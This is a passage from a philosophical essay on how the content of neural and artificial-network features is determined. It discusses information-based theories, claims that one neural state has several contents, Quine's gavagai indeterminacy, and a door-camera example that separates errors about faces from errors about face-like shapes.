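Heemskerk thinks such facts include too much. Faces occur together with hands, for instance, but hands play no part in recognizing faces. Much as in his theory maxMI, he therefore also requires that earlier parts of the system be able to detect the content and that later parts be able to decode it. Heemskerk admits that researchers still need to test whether the monkeys' brains decode shape as Chang and Tsao suppose.

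These limits improve on mutual information alone. The breed of dog shared as much information with the ten-image feature as "dog" did, but later units cannot recover the breed from a feature that fires equally for poodles and other dogs. If "dog" and "snout" always occur together, however, later units can recover both equally well.

Heemskerk also concedes that "face" in the original example is a gloss, since Chang and Tsao give no technical definition of it. He takes the content of the shape cells to be a precisely defined range of shapes, and he considers any remaining indeterminacy harmless as long as the rival descriptions pick out the same phenomena. This is a good reply to the view that scientists choose contents freely. But it does not give every state a single content, and Heemskerk does not think a theory has to.

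### One neural state, several contents

In *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, Hacohen and Vishne note that neuroscientists often say one neural state represents several things at once. They argue that a state can do this only if the scientists' interests help to determine its content.

They explain the idea with two neurons whose firing depends on two properties, X and Y:

n₁ = ½X + ½Y and n₂ = ½X − ½Y.

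Neither neuron's firing rate is enough by itself to determine X or Y. If n₁ is 4, for example, X and Y could be 6 and 2, or 5 and 3. But the pair of neurons tracks both properties, because the sum of the two firing rates is always X and the difference, n₁ − n₂, is always Y.

Hacohen and Vishne's main real example is a 2013 experiment by Valerio Mante and colleagues. Two monkeys watched moving dots, some red and some green, and a cue told them whether to report the main direction of movement or the main colour. Most of the recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex responded to a mixture of things, such as movement, colour and the monkey's choice. But movement and colour corresponded to roughly perpendicular directions in the activity of the whole population, and researchers could read both from the same trials. Hacohen and Vishne conclude that a single neural state represented both.

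Their argument then depends on the premise that representation is exclusive, so that to represent X is to represent only X. They compare it to marriage, which most countries limit to one spouse at a time, and contrast it with friendship. Someone could be legally married to one person in one country and to another in a second, but only because each marriage holds relative to a country. Similarly, they argue, a neural state can represent both movement and colour only if it represents each relative to something different, such as a different function. Both functions may exist in nature, but only researchers single one out, by concentrating on it and ignoring the other.

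To support the premise, Hacohen and Vishne consider a state that represents "red or moving left". Its response to a green thing moving left is correct, but would be an error if the state represented "red". The two contents therefore have different conditions for being correct, but this does not show that one state cannot have both, because the response could be wrong about one content and right about the other. They also restrict this part of the argument to properties that do not always occur together, so it does not apply to exact ties.

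Even if a state can represent only one thing relative to a given function, it is unclear why anyone has to consider one function at a time. A passenger on a moving train is at rest relative to the train and in motion relative to the ground. Both are true at once, even if nobody thinks about either. In the same way, a state could represent movement relative to one function and colour relative to another without a researcher choosing between them.

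### How much multiplicity do ties explain?

A tie-tolerant account allows a state to have every content that no other content beats, so it can give a state several contents without an interpreter when those contents tie. Movement and colour are not tied, because Mante and colleagues varied them independently. If the population's activity on some trial guarantees both that the dots are mostly red and that they are mostly moving left, the two combine into one content, as "mammal" and "outdoors" did. The account then gives the whole state that combined content, not the two that Hacohen and Vishne describe.

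If we treat the two directions in the population's activity as separate features, each has its own content and no single feature has both. Hacohen and Vishne would object that the vehicle is the whole population, since many neurons contribute to each direction. But different quantities can depend on the same things, as a rectangle's area and perimeter both depend on its length and width.

Researchers choose which of infinitely many directions to examine. But they can check whether later parts of the system use a given direction, for example by changing the activity along it, as experimenters have done with artificial networks. The interpreter's interests may determine which features get studied without determining what those features represent.

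Tie tolerance is therefore relevant only when several meanings fit a feature equally well, as "dog" and "snout" do for a network that only ever receives pictures from the kennel camera. Much of the remaining multiplicity seems to come from describing several features as one state, or from one state having several functions.

People outside a system can sometimes give its states new contents. Baker and colleagues describe a security system that identifies people by their brain activity, treating the recorded pattern as a signature whatever it represents in the brain. Likewise, an engineer who connects a network's snout feature to an alarm for stray dogs may give the feature a new function, and so perhaps a new content. The engineer does this by building something that uses the feature, and changing its label in a database would not have the same effect.

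### Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts

W. V. O. Quine gave a more general argument for indeterminacy in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. As *Concept Alignment* (2024) explains, the word might mean "rabbit", "temporal stage of a rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and all three fit anything the linguist could observe the speaker do. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate the speaker's word for "same", and could keep any of the three meanings by translating that word to fit.

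Underdetermination by the evidence so far can look like indeterminacy. *Intercepting the Kangaroo* (2026) describes experiments with invented languages in a miniature world of 32 scenes. The experimenters planted false meanings that matched the true ones on every scene shown so far and differed only on others. Learning by simple pointing or from statistics alone failed in every run, while a fuller procedure caught every planted meaning in the runs tested. The paper presents this as a practical version of Quine's problem, but further evidence can separate the rival meanings because they differ on some scenes. *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (2014) argues that Quine was more concerned with meanings that nothing could separate, because they always apply in the same situations.

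The tie between "dog" and "snout" is local because it arises from a particular collection or camera, and other features need not have one like it. But Quine's rivals are available for every feature, however we train or test it, because we can always replace "dog" with "undetached dog part" and "snout" with "undetached snout part". His argument therefore gives us no reason to trust one label less than another, and finding that a feature has no local ties does not answer it.

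In the discussion of Gualtiero's post, Egan and Daniel Weiskopf both say that Quine's alternatives defeat the naturalistic theories of content proposed so far. Dan Ryder replies that a visual tracking system evolved to track objects, not undetached parts of objects, because the most natural account explains its evolution in terms of objects. Physicists similarly say that protons attract electrons, not that undetached parts of protons do. Ryder argues that anyone who rejects this preference for natural explanations in biology will have to reject it everywhere.

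Egan would answer that the preference for whole objects comes from our language. But the same could be said of "neuron" and "proton", and she does not treat neuroscience and physics as glosses. So Quine's argument is a poor reason to think that content in particular depends on the interpreter. *Concept Alignment* suggests that people and AI systems should rely on a shared conceptual structure to understand each other, not on language alone. Such a structure might show that a network's "rabbit" feature corresponds to our own concept, whatever that concept refers to, but it would not settle which of Quine's rival interpretations is correct.

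### What does plural content cost?

If a feature has several contents, whether we can still say when it makes a mistake depends on how those contents are tied. Contents tied by meaning always agree about errors. If a feature for isosceles triangles misses four of them and fires on six other triangles, it has made the same ten errors whether its content is "triangle with two equal sides" or "triangle with two equal angles". Any prediction or explanation that uses one content works equally well with the other, so we lose nothing by accepting both.

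Faces and face-like shapes are different. Suppose we train a network for a door camera on 1,000 pictures, of which 100 show faces, and nothing else in the pictures looks like a face. One of its features fires on exactly those 100. If the conditions of training determine content, "face" and "face-like shape" are tied. We then freeze the network and install the camera, which records some new cases:

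| New pictures | Response | If the content is "face" | If the content is "face-like shape" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 electrical outlets that look like faces | Fires | 5 false alarms | Correct |
| 3 visitors with scarves over their faces | Silent | 3 misses | Correct |

Baker and colleagues also use electrical outlets as an example. They point out that a brain area that responds to both faces and outlets makes no error if it represents "face or face-like object". But if its task is to identify other people, we can say it misrepresents the outlets.

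If the door camera's feature has both contents, it has made eight errors about faces and none about face-like shapes. To ask how often it is wrong, we now have to specify which content we mean. The owner of the door will care about the errors about faces, while an engineer checking whether the feature still works as it did in training may care about the errors about face-like shapes. Their interests determine which count matters to them, but don't change either count.

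Accepting both contents may even improve explanation. The outlets' shape explains why the feature fired, and the absence of a face explains why opening the door was a mistake. But accepting both limits prediction. Before the feature is tested on an outlet, someone who takes its content to be "face" would expect it not to fire, while someone who takes it to be "face-like shape" would expect it to fire, assuming in each case that it responds correctly. Someone who accepts both can predict its response only where the two contents agree. For the outlet, they would have to examine the network or run the test.

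Accepting tied contents is also different from adding a new content whenever a feature makes a mistake. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, imagines someone whose internal state tracks an acquaintance named John, and who one day says "Hi, John" to a stranger named Tom. We could avoid calling this an error by saying that the state represents "John or Tom". Rupert compares this to overfitting, in which a statistical model matches its existing data so closely that it predicts new data badly. The next time Tom appears, for example, the person might recognize the mistake and say nothing. The door camera's "face" and "face-like shape" were already tied before the first outlet appeared, so nobody added either to excuse an error.
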